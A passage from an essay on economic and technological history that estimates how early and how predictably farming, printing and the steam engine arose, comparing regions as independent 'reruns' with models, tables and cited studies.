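where r is the growth rate when food is plentiful. If r is 1% a year, a population that starts at 1% of the limit reaches 99% in about 920 years. Filling the whole Old World from 10,000 people takes about 1,400 years. Yet people with fully modern abilities had lived through some 30,000 years of ice age without farming. Population pressure would have arrived long before farming did, so it can't explain the date.

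The claim that farming was compulsory is harder to defend. The Jomon people of Japan lived in settled villages, ate a lot of plants and made pottery by 11,000 years ago, but they grew no clearly domesticated crops until about 3,000 years ago. Neither Californians, who depended heavily on acorns, nor Australians took up farming before Europeans came. Farmers in the Great Basin of North America and in southern Sweden went back to foraging for a time. Richerson and colleagues accept that any stage of the process could be several thousand years longer or shorter. Their theory therefore predicts when farming could first have begun more precisely than when it did begin.

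A later study found a similar pattern in local climates. According to Cosmos' *Agriculture arose from surplus, not hunger*, domestication arose thousands of years apart in different places, but in every known centre it arose when conditions were improving and could support more people. This supports the idea that good conditions allowed farming to begin, and suggests that the start of the Holocene was not the only climatic change that mattered.

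### An earlier warm period and an earlier experiment

Archaeologists have found no sign of farming in the previous warm period, which began about 130,000 years ago. This suggests that a warm climate alone was not enough for agriculture to begin. Richerson and colleagues reply that people then did not yet behave like later humans, and that the climate may have been less steady than in the Holocene.

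The evidence on climate in the last interglacial is mixed. Antarctic ice suggests a short, sharp peak of warmth instead of a long plateau, but carbon dioxide stayed high for about 20,000 years, and some records suggest a stable stretch from 127,000 to 117,000 years ago. In the Holocene, people in all ten regions in the table began farming within a shorter period than that stable stretch. Farming therefore probably had some prerequisite besides climate, perhaps a cultural or mental one. This is difficult to test, because archaeologists rely largely on the things people made to judge how modern their behaviour was.

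The timing of agriculture depends heavily on when people acquired the missing prerequisite. Suppose history were rerun many times from 200,000 years ago, and that in 10% of reruns people acquired it early enough to start farming 125,000 years ago, while in the other 90% they started 11,500 years ago. The standard deviation would be about 34,000 years and the relative spread 0.19, nearly twenty times the figure from the table. The 10% is invented, but a small delay can matter this much when a transition is possible only during rare warm periods, because a society that just misses one may have to wait 100,000 years for the next.

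Plant remains from Ohalo II, a site on the Sea of Galilee, suggest that some people knew how to cultivate plants long before they lived by farming. Foragers camped there about 23,000 years ago, close to the coldest part of the ice age. In 2015 the archaeobotanist Ainit Snir and colleagues reported wild cereals from the site along with weeds that thrive in tilled ground, and interpreted them as evidence of a small trial of cultivation. If they are right, people were planting cereals more than 11,000 years before farming took hold in the region.

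Ohalo II would disprove the claim that nobody could grow anything in the ice age, but a brief experiment that led nowhere is consistent with Richerson and colleagues' view that people could not have kept going long enough to depend on crops. They expected people to have taken small steps towards intensive plant use, and back again, throughout that period. In Mokyr's terms, the obstacle was the selection of a technique, not the knowledge behind it.

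### Seasons and storage

Another gap in the climate argument, according to Matranga, is that people in some places closer to the Equator lived in climates similar to those of the Holocene for tens of thousands of years without farming. Matranga proposes that a larger difference between the seasons triggered farming instead. By 12,000 years ago, slow changes in the Earth's orbit had made the seasons in the Northern Hemisphere stronger than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. Foragers then had plenty of food for part of the year and very little for the rest. Storing food would even this out, but people who depend on a granary have to live near it. Once they had settled, they could begin farming much more easily.

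Matranga's model describes one band with two places to live. A hill yields 1 + σ units of food in July and 1 − σ in December. A valley yields nothing in July and 1 − σ + γ in December. Here σ is the strength of the seasons and γ is the extra food the band gets by moving to the valley for the winter. Nomads eat the best of both places but can't store anything. Settlers stay on the hill, store the summer surplus and eat 1 unit in each season. If people's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of what they eat, so that going short hurts more than a feast helps, settling is better when

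(1 + σ)(1 − σ + γ) < 1

The band should settle once σ exceeds 0.37 if γ is 0.1, or 0.56 if γ is 0.2. Settlers eat less in total, 2 units instead of 2 + γ, but they avoid the lean season. Skeletons from the central Ohio Valley fit this trade-off. Nomadic foragers there averaged 165 cm tall and had about 11 Harris lines each, which are marks left in bone by interrupted growth. The first farmers were about 3 cm shorter but had only four lines.

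To test the theory, Matranga combined a simulation of the world's climate over the past 22,000 years with dates for the invention or adoption of farming. The analysis included 587 of the simulation's 1,024 land cells, those that were warm and wet enough on average. In the preferred estimate, an extra 8°C between summer and winter is associated with farming starting about 1,500 years earlier, although the paper's introduction gives 1,000 years. The most seasonal places would have adopted farming some 4,000 years before places with no seasons. Seasonality could therefore explain a good part of the differences in timing between regions. That part would not be due to luck, since the same places would have strong seasons each time history was rerun.

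Matranga's data include only seven inventions of farming. With no temperature difference between the seasons, the estimated chance that people in a given cell invent farming in a given 500 years is about 1 in 20,000. It rises to 1 in 2,600 at the average difference of 12°C, and to 1 in 77 at 33°C. At the average difference, people in a given cell would invent farming about once every 1.3 million years, but people somewhere among 587 such cells would do so about every 2,200 years. In a world with no seasons, that interval would be about 17,000 years. Taken literally, these rates would have produced farming at least once in the last 30,000 years of the ice age. Weak seasons alone therefore probably don't explain why farming never took hold then, and the unstable climate and low carbon dioxide may also have mattered.

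The statistical result is also somewhat fragile. When Matranga leaves out places that never adopted farming, seasonality is no longer significantly linked to the date farming was invented, though it is still linked to the date people settled down. The archaeological evidence supports the theory better, since the seven sequences confirm 22 of the 28 predictions Matranga checked. Mesoamerica is one of the exceptions, because people there began to farm before they settled or stored much food.

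### Property and the problem of going first

Climate and seasons may explain when farming became worthwhile, but most of the groups that could have started farming did not. Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, estimate that tens of thousands of largely separate populations existed at the end of the ice age and that perhaps a dozen at most began farming on their own. They doubt that ignorance was the reason, since foragers had to be experts on plants and animals. They also doubt that early farmers got more food per hour of work than foragers did. They propose that the obstacle was a lack of property rights.

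Most mobile foragers shared food widely. Someone who cleared a field, planted it and waited months would have had to share the harvest with people who had done none of the work, so there was little reason to start. Private ownership would have given them a reason, but no one could introduce it alone, because a claim to a field is worthless unless most of the group respects it. Ownership also made little sense for foragers, whose food was scattered and often moved. Foraging with sharing and farming with ownership were therefore both stable, and a group could move from one to the other only if enough members changed their behaviour at about the same time.

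The wait for such a change depends heavily on how often people experiment. For example, a group of 20 adults might switch only if at least eight try the new rules in the same generation. If each adult has a 5% chance of trying them, the group has about a 1 in 350,000 chance of switching per generation. If each has a 10% chance, the group's chance rises to about 1 in 2,400. Doubling the rate of experiment therefore shortens the average wait nearly 150-fold. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a small difference in customs or group size could shift the date by a very long time.

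Bowles and Choi had already simulated the process in *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (2013), with people who live in groups, occasionally change their behaviour and sometimes move to another group. The yield from farming in each cycle depends on how volatile the climate was, which Bowles and Choi estimated from ice cores at 20-year intervals (The Conversation, *Why we think the very first farmers were small groups*). In the simulation, farming and property rights emerged together, around when farming appears in the archaeological record.

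This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because every run receives the same climate record, which becomes calm at the same date. The timing therefore comes partly from the input. The modellers also had to choose many values that nobody can measure, such as how often people moved between groups. Gallagher, Shennan and Thomas (2015) rebuilt the model and varied these values together. They found that property rights, the size and structure of groups, and people's reluctance to change all mattered, and that farming could emerge without being more productive than foraging. The idea therefore doesn't depend on one particular choice of values, but we can't use the simulations to estimate how widely the real date would have varied.

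Luck could largely have decided which group farmed first, even if the date of the first farming anywhere was fairly predictable. If 12 of 20,000 populations began farming independently over 7,000 years, the average population would have waited about 12 million years to start on its own, but a new start would have come somewhere in the world about every 600 years. This calculation somewhat exaggerates the average population's wait, because many groups learned farming from neighbours before they had a chance to begin independently.

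### The Americas and Eurasia as two reruns

Kremer (1993) points out in *Population Growth and Technological Change* that the end of the ice age separated the Old World, the Americas and Australia. The people of the Americas and Eurasia then had almost no contact until 1492. They had common ancestors and started with similar stone tools, so their histories come close to being two independent runs from the same starting point about 12,000 years ago. Within each hemisphere, however, people, crops and techniques moved between regions, so Mesoamerica and the Andes don't count as two fully separate cases.

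The next table compares conventional dates for some major developments, all of them approximate.

| Development | Southwest Asia | Mesoamerica | Andes and nearby lowlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crops | 9500 BCE | 8000 BCE | 8000 BCE |
| Large settlements | 7000 BCE | 1400 BCE | 2600 BCE |
| Smelted metal | 5000 BCE | 650 CE | 700 BCE |
| First states | 3500 BCE | 200 BCE | 200 CE |
| Writing | 3300 BCE | 500 BCE | none |

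The first states appeared about 6,000 years after the first crops in Southwest Asia, 7,800 years after in Mesoamerica and 8,200 years after in the Andes. These lags are fairly similar for societies on opposite sides of the world. But Mesoamerica was more than twice as fast as Southwest Asia if the lag is measured from when people lived mainly on crops. Southwest Asian villagers were living mainly on farmed food by about 7500 BCE, some 4,000 years before the first states there. Maize became a staple in Mesoamerica only about 4,000 years ago, and the first states followed within about 1,800 years.

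*Transition to Agriculture and First State Presence* (Borcan, Olsson and Putterman, 2018) confirms the link between farming and states in a larger comparison, using dates for the first state in the territory of each modern country. Places that relied on farming earlier also had states earlier, in every subset of the data. The relationship was much the same whether outsiders had imposed the state or it had developed locally. That makes it harder to interpret the lag between farming and states as the time a farming society needs to develop a state. Conquerors may have gone first to places with a surplus worth taxing, so only states that arose locally can show how long that development takes.

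Geography also affected the lag. *The Origins of States* describes a comparison by Schönholzer and François of regions with similar farming histories. Change came faster after domestication where the surrounding land confined farmers, as on the Kachi Plain in Pakistan.

Developments followed broadly the same order in both hemispheres. Crops came before large settlements, which came before states, and in Southwest Asia and Mesoamerica writing appeared within a few centuries of the first states. But many details differed. People in the Levant settled in villages before they farmed, while Mesoamericans grew squash while still moving from place to place. Larson and colleagues note that people in the Americas domesticated crops thousands of years before animals, but in Africa, Arabia and India animals came first. Southwest Asians smelted copper long before they had states or writing, whereas Mesoamericans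 had both before they learned metalworking, which probably reached them from South America. The Inca ran a large empire without writing as we know it, keeping records on knotted cords.

Wheeled transport is the best-known mismatch between continents. People in western Eurasia were using carts by about 3500 BCE. Mesoamerican craftsmen understood the principle, since they made small figures of animals on wheels, but they did not develop carts because they had no oxen or horses to pull them.

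Nobody in the Americas smelted iron before 1492, but that may only reflect a later start in smelting copper. In Southwest Asia, about 3,800 years passed between the first smelted copper and the widespread use of iron around 1200 BCE. With the same interval, iron would have become widespread in the Andes around 3100 CE. The arrival of Europeans ended independent development in the Americas, so we can't tell whether technology there was on a different path or would eventually have included iron.

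### Population, animals and land

Kremer has a general explanation for why some isolated regions developed faster. One person's invention can benefit everybody, so a larger population should produce more useful ideas and improve its technology faster. Better technology then supports more people. In a simple version of this model, a population P grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

dP/dt = g · P²

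where g is a constant. Starting from P₀, the time needed to reach a much larger population is about 1/(g·P₀), so a region that begins with half as many people takes about twice as long.

The regions that rising seas separated fit this prediction. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes Kremer's ranking of their technology in 1500. The Old World, with the most land, came first, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, then Australia, and finally Tasmania, whose people lacked even boomerangs and bone tools. A random ranking of the four regions would match their order by land area one time in 24.

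Tasmania's roughly 4,000 people had no outside contact from about 10,000 years ago until 1642, according to Diamond's *How to Get Rich*. The society of about 200 people on nearby Flinders Island died out, as Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* recounts. A very small society can lose techniques faster than it invents them, so in some reruns of history a transition might never happen.

However, large regions have other advantages besides population. In *Jared Diamond Talk*, Diamond argues that more societies on a continent mean more chances for someone to adopt an invention, and that most societies get most of their technology from outside. Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate. Southwest Asia was unusually rich in wild grasses with large seeds, and Larson and colleagues find that it was the only place where people domesticated farm animals in the early Holocene.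 Cattle and horses later pulled ploughs and carts, which llamas could not do. Population, animals and geography all favoured Eurasia, and with only two large cases nobody can separate their effects or say how much of its lead was luck. If the lead came mainly from the land and its species, Eurasia would be ahead in nearly every rerun of history from 12,000 years ago.

### How much the shared trigger fixed

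The climatic trigger for farming may not have had a fixed date. The ice age would have ended at roughly the same time in every rerun, because changes in the Earth's orbit don't depend on human history, but a cold spell that interrupted the warming may have depended on how meltwater happened to disturb the currents of the North Atlantic. Between about 14,500 and 12,900 years ago, when the climate had already warmed, people in the Levant were living in villages and harvesting wild wheat and barley. Glacial conditions then returned for more than a thousand years, in the cold spell called the Younger Dryas. Many archaeologists have thought this hardship pushed people into farming, but Richerson and colleagues see it as a setback, and Bowles and Choi also place the start of farming in improving conditions. If they are right, farming might have begun a thousand years or more sooner without the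 cold spell.

The timing of the climate trigger matters much more for when farming first began anywhere than for when it began in a particular region. Suppose the trigger's date would vary by about 1,000 years across reruns, and that each of the ten regions in the table then had the same constant chance per year of starting, with the observed average wait of 4,450 years. The first region would start about 445 years after the trigger on average, with a standard deviation of 445 years. Combining this with the variation in the trigger gives a total spread of about 1,100 years, mostly due to the climate. For a particular region, combining the observed spread of 2,500 years with the variation in the trigger gives about 2,700 years, mostly due to local conditions and luck. The real regions were not equally promising, and Southwest Asia, with its grasses and strong seasons, might have gone first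 in most reruns. If so, the spread for any one region would be smaller, because part of the 2,500 years reflects permanent differences between regions.

Where farming began early, it also took a long time to have much effect. It needed about 4,000 years to spread from the Near East to the Atlantic coast of Europe. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* reports that the first farmers of the Fertile Crescent multiplied no faster than foragers in western North America, and that farming's potential for explosive growth is hard to detect before the middle of the Holocene. The gap between the hemispheres grew after farming began. Their first crops appeared about 1,500 years apart, their first states about 3,300 years apart, and their first smelted metal about 4,300 years apart.

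## Printing in East Asia and in Europe

Printing allows a second comparison between distant societies, and its dates are much better known than those for farming. But East Asia and Europe were never as isolated from each other as Eurasia and the Americas were, so Europeans may have learned about printing from Asia instead of inventing it independently.

### From carved blocks to metal type

East Asian printers began by carving a page of text in reverse into a woodblock, inking the block and pressing paper against it. The oldest surviving example, a Buddhist scroll found in Korea, dates from about 750. The Diamond Sutra followed in China in 868 (Nadal and Paterson, 2023, *From Jikji to Gutenberg*).

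Movable type replaces the block with separate pieces, usually one per character, which the printer can rearrange and reuse. Bi Sheng, a Chinese commoner, made the first in the 1040s from baked clay. The Koreans later cast type in bronze, and they had working metal type two centuries before anyone in Europe. According to the University of Utah's *What is the earliest book printed from cast-metal moveable type*, they printed a Buddhist poem with it in 1239, and the oldest surviving book printed from metal type is the Jikji, a Buddhist anthology printed in Cheongju in 1377. Yoo and Yun argue in *Discovery of the New World's Oldest Extant Metal-Type-Printed Book* that an original copy of the 1239 book also survives, but the Utah account accepts only a later woodblock edition.

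Craftsmen in the medieval Islamic world also printed with blocks from about the tenth century. Most surviving examples are amulets, strips of paper bearing prayers and verses from the Quran. *From Jikji to Gutenberg* (Archetype Publications), the comparison project's book, includes a technical examination of seven of them. The printers had paper and literate customers, but as far as anyone knows they never printed books.

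In Europe, the goldsmith Johannes Gutenberg experimented with printing in Strasbourg between 1438 and 1444, according to History of Information's *Gutenberg Begins Experimentation on Printing*, and then moved to Mainz. Princeton University Library's *The Beginning of Printing in Mainz* dates the first crude fragments from his shop to 1453 or slightly earlier, though this is not certain. It dates a much better version of the type to autumn 1454. His Bible appeared in about 1455.

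Gutenberg had at least one rival. Procopius Waldfoghel, a silversmith from Prague, worked in Avignon from 1444 to 1446 on what his contracts call "artificial writing". The contracts mention metal letters and a screw, and they bound his partners to secrecy. In 1446 he agreed to supply a Jewish acquaintance named Davin with 27 Hebrew letters in exchange for lessons in dyeing. The deal collapsed within weeks. According to Mosaic's *Did a 15th-Century Jew Beat Gutenberg to the Printing Press* (2022), Davin kept 48 letters cast in iron and some instruments for writing in Latin letters. No undisputed printed page from Avignon survives, so it is unclear whether Waldfoghel was printing whole pages or only stamping letters one at a time.

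### What Gutenberg's system needed

Gutenberg combined several technologies, most of which were old. The table's dates for paper come from *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011), a study of printing's effects on European cities.

| Part | When Europeans had it |
|---|---|
| Screw press | Roman times, for wine and olive oil |
| Engraving and casting metal | antiquity, for coins, seals and ornaments |
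| Oil-based ink | drying oils by the twelfth century, printers' ink about 1450 |
| Paper mills | tenth century in Islamic Spain and Sicily, 20 places in Catalonia and Italy by 1300, Germany from 1390 |
| Buyers for books | a growing trade from the thirteenth century |

The type was the most difficult part, because it had to be hard but not brittle and keep its shape as it cooled. Printers managed this with a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, which they kept secret. The first known published instructions for casting type date from 1540.

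By the traditional account, Gutenberg cut each letter on a steel punch, struck it into copper to make a mould, and cast many identical copies from it. In 2001 Paul Needham and Blaise Agüera y Arcas compared the letters in a papal document he printed in 1456 and found far more variation than one mould per letter would produce. They suggested that he had cast his type in sand, a cruder method that metalworkers already used for other things. If so, other printers may have contributed to the mass production of type, and Gutenberg's breakthrough was smaller and easier than the traditional account implies.

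Paper was the last of the materials to arrive. Printers could use parchment, but it was expensive, and BnF's *Medieval book production* (2023) reports that demand for books had already outgrown supply. The number of buyers was also growing. Buringh and Van Zanden's *Charting the “Rise of the West”* (2009) estimates how many books Western Europe produced from the sixth century to the eighteenth, and finds that universities and laypeople had overtaken monasteries as the main source of demand by the later Middle Ages. Vikidia's *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800* reproduces their estimates of 1.8 million manuscripts in the thirteenth century, 2.7 million in the fourteenth and 5.0 million in the fifteenth.

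### How early, and how long without Gutenberg

A European press could have appeared as early as about 1300, in Italy or Catalonia, a century and a half before Gutenberg. This is a rough inference from the dates above, and historians have not established it. It assumes that a good metalworker of 1300 could have found the alloy and the ink by trial and error, that a printer needed paper from nearby, and that the market was already big enough.

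The assumption about the market is the weakest. Western Europe produced about 18,000 manuscripts a year in the thirteenth century. A shop that printed ten editions a year, each of 200 copies, would have had to sell 2,000 books a year, equal to 11% of that output. In the fifteenth century, the same number of books would have equalled only 4% of manuscript output. A single press might have survived in a university town such as Bologna in 1300, but dozens of competing presses probably could not have. If printing needed a market of fifteenth-century size to take hold, the earliest plausible date is nearer 1400.

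Europeans could also have printed books from carved blocks, without metal type or a press. UCLA's *The Invention and Spread of Printing* notes that they were stamping patterns on cloth with wooden blocks long before Gutenberg. Yet nobody in Europe is known to have printed a book this way before the fifteenth century. Difficulty casting metal can't explain that delay, which suggests that demand was too low or that the idea had not occurred to anyone in a position to use it.

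How long Europe would have waited for a printing press without Gutenberg depends on the hazard rate, the chance per year that someone else would have succeeded. Two serious attempts are on record in the 15 years from 1438 to 1453, Gutenberg's and Waldfoghel's. If attempts had continued at that rate and each had a one in four chance of success, the hazard rate would be 3.3% a year. The average wait would be 30 years, and there would be an 18% chance that Europe still had no press after 50 years.

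That rate of attempts may be too high, because it comes from the years around a success. Counting from 1400 gives two attempts in about 50 years, a hazard rate of 1% and an average wait of 100 years. But failed attempts leave few traces. Historians learned of Waldfoghel only in 1890, when a researcher published the contracts from Avignon's notarial archives. Dittmar also mentions an attempt in Haarlem, though the evidence for it is mostly testimony from much later. The market was growing too, so more people would have had a reason to try. An average wait of a few decades therefore seems more likely than a century.

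This estimate treats the two attempts as independent. Gutenberg's Strasbourg experiments ended in about 1444, the year Waldfoghel first appears in the Avignon records, so news of Gutenberg's work could have inspired Waldfoghel's. If it did, then without Gutenberg his best-documented rival would not have tried either, and printing would have taken longer to arrive than estimated.

### Whether Europe learned from Asia

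Kim (2018), in *Korea's Possible Contribution to the Printing Technology in Europe*, argues that Gutenberg got the idea of metal type from Korea, but admits that no record connects the two. One piece of evidence is a 1333 letter from Pope John XXII to a ruler whom Kim identifies as the king of Korea. If that identification is right, the letter shows that Europeans were in contact with Korea, but it does not mention printing and predates Gutenberg's experiments by a century.

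The other is a story that the former US vice-president Al Gore told in Seoul in 2005. Gore said that Gutenberg had talked with a friend, an emissary who had returned from Korea with drawings and notes on metal type. He cited a printing museum in Basel as his source, but the museum had not answered Kim's request for the research by the end of 2016. Supporters of the theory identify the friend as the German cardinal Nicholas of Cusa and believe he encountered Korean printing on a mission to the East. The historian Barend ter Haar objected that Nicholas never went further than Constantinople.

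The techniques also differed. Korean printers used bronze type and rubbed the paper by hand, while Gutenberg used a lead alloy, an oily ink and a press. He may have cast his type in sand, a method Koreans also used, but European metalworkers had long known sand casting and did not need to learn it from Korea. Even China was slow to adopt metal type for books. Hua Sui, the first Chinese printer known to have used it for books, began in 1490, and historians have no concrete evidence that he learned it from Korea. If the technique took 250 years to reach a neighbouring country, or never reached it, a rapid spread to Mainz looks less likely.

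Researchers have scanned Korean printed pages and pages of Gutenberg's Bible with powerful X-rays to compare traces of ink and metal. In Inverse's *X-rays could reveal the secrets hidden in Gutenberg's first Bibles*, the team concedes that it can't say whether one tradition affected the other. Even similar materials could have independent origins. The Marriott Library's *Collaborative Research Project Highlights Earliest Printed Books* calls the two traditions "what appears to be independent developments".

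A weaker kind of influence is more plausible. Europeans got paper from China by way of the Islamic world, and travellers such as Marco Polo described Chinese paper money. Kim also thinks that European woodcuts from around 1400 imitated Chinese prints. A rumour that people elsewhere printed books could have been enough to make a goldsmith try, even if he knew nothing of their methods.

Printing's value as a rerun depends on whether Gutenberg invented movable type independently or got the idea from Asia. Europe can count as a separate run only from the time it had paper, because paper came from Asia either way. If Gutenberg's invention was independent, we can compare how long each region took to get from paper to movable type. China had paper by about 100 CE and movable type about 940 years later, while Europe took about 500 years from its first paper mills. If the idea came from Asia, the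 European interval partly measures how slowly news travelled, and printing in Europe might have started much later without the Asian example. The evidence favours independent invention but can't exclude a borrowed idea, so the 500 years should count as less than a full second observation.

### Why movable type did not replace woodblocks in China

Inventing movable type did not by itself change a society. By the time type could have made a difference in China, the country already had a large trade in printed books, because woodblocks suited it well. Woodblock printing needed few tools and no machinery, and publishers could store the blocks and print more copies as demand arose. The 81,258 blocks of a Buddhist canon carved in thirteenth-century Korea are still usable.

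The Chinese script made type expensive. Gutenberg's Bible used about 290 different pieces of type, including punctuation and abbreviations, but a Chinese printer needed thousands of different characters and many copies of the common ones. Craftsmen carved about 250,000 wooden types for one imperial project in the 1770s.

A simple calculation shows how the script and the market worked together. Suppose that carving a page on a block costs c, setting it in type costs s, and a set of type costs F. A publisher prints P different pages, each on n separate occasions, and reuses the type for other pages in between. Type is cheaper than blocks only if

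F + n·s·P < c·P

If setting a page costs a fifth as much as carving it, and each page goes to press only once, a set of type costing as much as 500 carved pages pays for itself after 625 pages. A set costing as much as 10,000 carved pages pays for itself only after 12,500 pages. But if the publisher reprints every page five times, type never saves money, even if the set is free. These costs are invented, but they show why a European printer could gain from type while a Chinese publisher who reprinted old books in small batches had little reason to change.

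The Korean government paid for bronze type, which was extremely expensive. It used the type to print approved texts quickly and sent these to provincial officials, who had woodblocks cut to print more copies.

### Why Arabic type came late to the Ottoman Empire

Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Ottoman Constantinople by about 1500, and Armenian and Greek presses followed. Italian printers had produced a book in Arabic type by 1514. But the first official press for Turkish in Arabic script, run by Ibrahim Müteferrika, did not publish a book until 1729, and printing in that script became common only in the nineteenth century.

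Historians have not found the decrees of 1485 and 1515 in which sultans supposedly banned printing, the usual explanation for the Ottoman delay. Reports of the bans come mainly from European writers. Müteferrika did need the sultan's permission, which excluded religious books, some of the easiest to sell. The script was another obstacle. Arabic letters join together and change shape with their position in a word, so a good set of type needed several hundred different pieces. The result still disappointed readers used to fine handwriting, which scribes already supplied. Lithography, a nineteenth-century method that can reproduce handwriting from a flat stone, removed much of this difficulty. Ignorance of the invention can't explain the delay, but it is unclear how much came from politics and how much from the script and weak demand.

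### Books and cities in Western Europe

Western Europe changed much faster. Buringh and Van Zanden count 12.6 million printed books in the second half of the fifteenth century, 217 million in the sixteenth century and 984 million in the eighteenth. Our World in Data quotes them as saying that Western Europe produced some 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century.

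Book production was already growing before Gutenberg. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* finds that output had been doubling every 104 years, and then doubled every 43. At the old rate, production would have risen from 5 million manuscripts in the fifteenth century to about 10 million books in the sixteenth, roughly a twentieth of the actual number. The manuscript figures depend on many corrections for lost and unevenly preserved books, and the printed totals are probably too low, so the real change in the growth rate could be larger or smaller than estimated.

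Book prices fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, according to Dittmar. Few income records survive for individual cities, so he uses population to estimate printing's effect on the economy. He compares cities where printers set up presses before 1500 with otherwise similar cities without them. Both groups grew at about the same rate before 1500. In the following century, the average city grew by 0.27 log points, or about 31%, and the cities with early presses grew by an extra 0.19 log points, or about 21%. On this estimate, printing accounted for 18% of city growth.

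Printers may have picked cities that were about to prosper anyway. Dittmar therefore uses each city's distance from Mainz, where at first only a few men knew how to make type. Cities closer to Mainz were more likely to get a press early, for reasons that should have little to do with their prospects. With this method, the estimated effect rises to 0.58 log points, or 78 percentage points, which would make printing responsible for 68% of city growth.

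This larger estimate has a standard error of 0.29, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large. Cities closer to Mainz also seem to have grown faster in the century before printing, by at least as much as afterwards, although the earlier figure is too imprecise to be statistically significant. The smaller estimate is safer, but it doesn't fully rule out that printers chose cities that would have grown faster anyway.

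Most of the benefit went to port cities. In other cities, the effect was small and not statistically significant. Dittmar attributes this difference to the hundreds of manuals on arithmetic, bookkeeping and trade that printers sold to merchants, which were most useful where long-distance trade was cheap. Economists have found no effect on the productivity of whole countries, though cheap books may have mattered more for later European science than for the economy of the time.

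### Idea, technique and effect

The table sets the dates for movable type side by side.

| Region | First attempts or first contact | Working metal type | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 1040s | by 1239 | nineteenth century |
| Western Europe | 1438 | 1454 | by 1500 |
| Ottoman Empire, in Arabic script | about 1500 | 1729 | nineteenth century |

In East Asia, working metal type came about 200 years after the first movable type, and took more than 600 years to come into widespread use. In Western Europe, the same two steps took about 16 years and 50 years, and printing's effect on cities appeared over the next century. An official Ottoman press first used the technique more than 200 years after the Ottomans' neighbours had perfected it.

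If woodblock printing counts, China made the transition well before Europe, since printed books were ordinary goods there by about 1100, some four centuries before they were in Europe. Europe was ahead by more than three centuries if the transition is dated by the spread of movable type.

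## How early the steam engine could have been built

People in several parts of the world took up farming and printing, but as far as anyone knows, only Europeans developed steam engines that did heavy work. With no second society to compare, the best evidence on timing is when each of the engine's prerequisites became available and how long people then took to combine them.

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 was the first that could drain a deep mine. A piston hung in an upright cylinder from one end of a rocking beam, and pump rods hung from the other. The weight of the rods held the piston up while steam filled the cylinder beneath it. A spray of cold water then condensed the steam. Steam takes up about 1,600 times as much room as the water it turns into, so condensing it left a partial vacuum. As the historian Anton Howes explains in *Why wasn't the steam engine invented earlier?* (2022),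 all the engine's power came from the atmosphere, which pushed the piston down and so pulled the rods up.

The first engine had a cylinder almost two feet wide and eight feet high, according to the University of Houston. It lifted about 130 gallons a minute from 150 feet down and produced about 5.5 horsepower. No suction pump can raise water more than about 34 feet, because a column of water that tall weighs as much as the air pushing it up. Newcomen got round this limit by using a piston much wider than the pump. If the piston has area A, the pump has area a, and the engine captures a share v of the air's pressure, it can balance a column of water of height

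h = 34 feet × v × A/a

With half the air's pressure and a piston three times as wide as the pump (nine times the area), that is 153 feet.

In the first century, Hero of Alexandria described a device in which steam entered a hollow ball and escaped through bent nozzles, making the ball spin. It had no piston and did not use condensation or air pressure. The University of Houston's *The Power of Air and Steam* notes that it delivered no usable power. People sometimes treat the device as a steam engine that the Romans failed to exploit, but a better version would have been a steam turbine, which engineers made practical only in the 1880s.

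### From air pressure to a working engine

In 1630 Giovanni Battista Baliani could not get a large copper siphon to carry water over a rise of more than 34 feet, and he asked Galileo why. In *The origins of the steam engine*, Howes traces how this puzzle led to Evangelista Torricelli's experiment of 1644. Torricelli used mercury, which is much denser than water, and concluded that suction is the weight of the atmosphere pushing liquid into an empty space.

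Otto von Guericke built a mechanical air pump in about 1650. By 1654 he was pumping the air out from under a piston so that the atmosphere would lift weights, and by 1672 he had lifted 1,200 kg. But someone had to work the pump. Christiaan Huygens, Denis Papin and others tried to make a vacuum faster by exploding gunpowder under the piston, but the residue clogged the device. In 1690 Papin built a model that used condensing steam instead. HistoryWorld's *History of Steam* explains that it was extremely slow because the same vessel served as boiler and cylinder and had to heat up and cool down for every stroke.

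Thomas Savery's pump, patented in 1698, had no piston. Condensing steam sucked water up into a vessel, and fresh steam then pushed it higher. Savery thought pistons wasted too much force in friction, according to Howes's *Sweet on Savery*. But his pump had to stand within about 30 feet of the water, which meant putting it deep inside the mine. It also needed high-pressure steam, and the American Physical Society's *July 2, 1698* (2018) says the poorly sealed joints made the engines prone to exploding.

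Newcomen's engine combined a piston like Papin's with rapid cooling like Savery's, though how much he knew of either is unclear. The American Physical Society says that Savery hired Newcomen as a blacksmith and let him copy Savery's engine, while Howes reports that Newcomen was allegedly unaware of that engine and may have read Papin. A friend of Newcomen's later described a lucky accident in which solder melted, cold water leaked into the steam, and a vacuum formed almost at once. Making the engine practical then took about another decade.

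| Prerequisite | Kind | When available |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling trapped air draws up water | knowledge | third century BCE |
| The atmosphere has weight | knowledge | 1644 |
| Air pressure can drive a piston | knowledge | 1654 |
| Condensing steam can do the same | knowledge | 1690 |
| Large, strong metal cylinders | craft | before 1600, from cannon-making |
| A piston that seals, with fast cooling | craft | by 1712 |
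| Buyers for better pumps | demand | by about 1600 |
| Mines with coal to waste | demand | by the seventeenth century |

The Romans could not have built a steam engine even if they had understood air pressure, because they lacked the metalworking skills. The historian Bret Devereaux, quoted in Isegoria's *None of the precursors were in place*, points out that European rulers had competed for three centuries to build better cannon, which are strong cylinders closed at one end. The Romans had no use for such cylinders and had not learned to make them. England also had early demand for better pumps. Forrester cites a count of 182 patents granted between 1561 and 1642, of which one in seven was for raising water. By 1640, then, Europe had both the skills and the demand, but nobody had explained air pressure.

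### Whether inventors needed the science

Howes used to accept that Newcomen's engine depended on this science, but now doubts it. The French engineer Salomon de Caus described a solar-powered fountain in 1615, almost three decades before Torricelli's experiment. Sunlight heated copper vessels and forced water out of them, and the vessels sucked up more water when they cooled at night. De Caus wrongly thought this happened because nature does not allow a vacuum, but the fountain could work without a correct theory.

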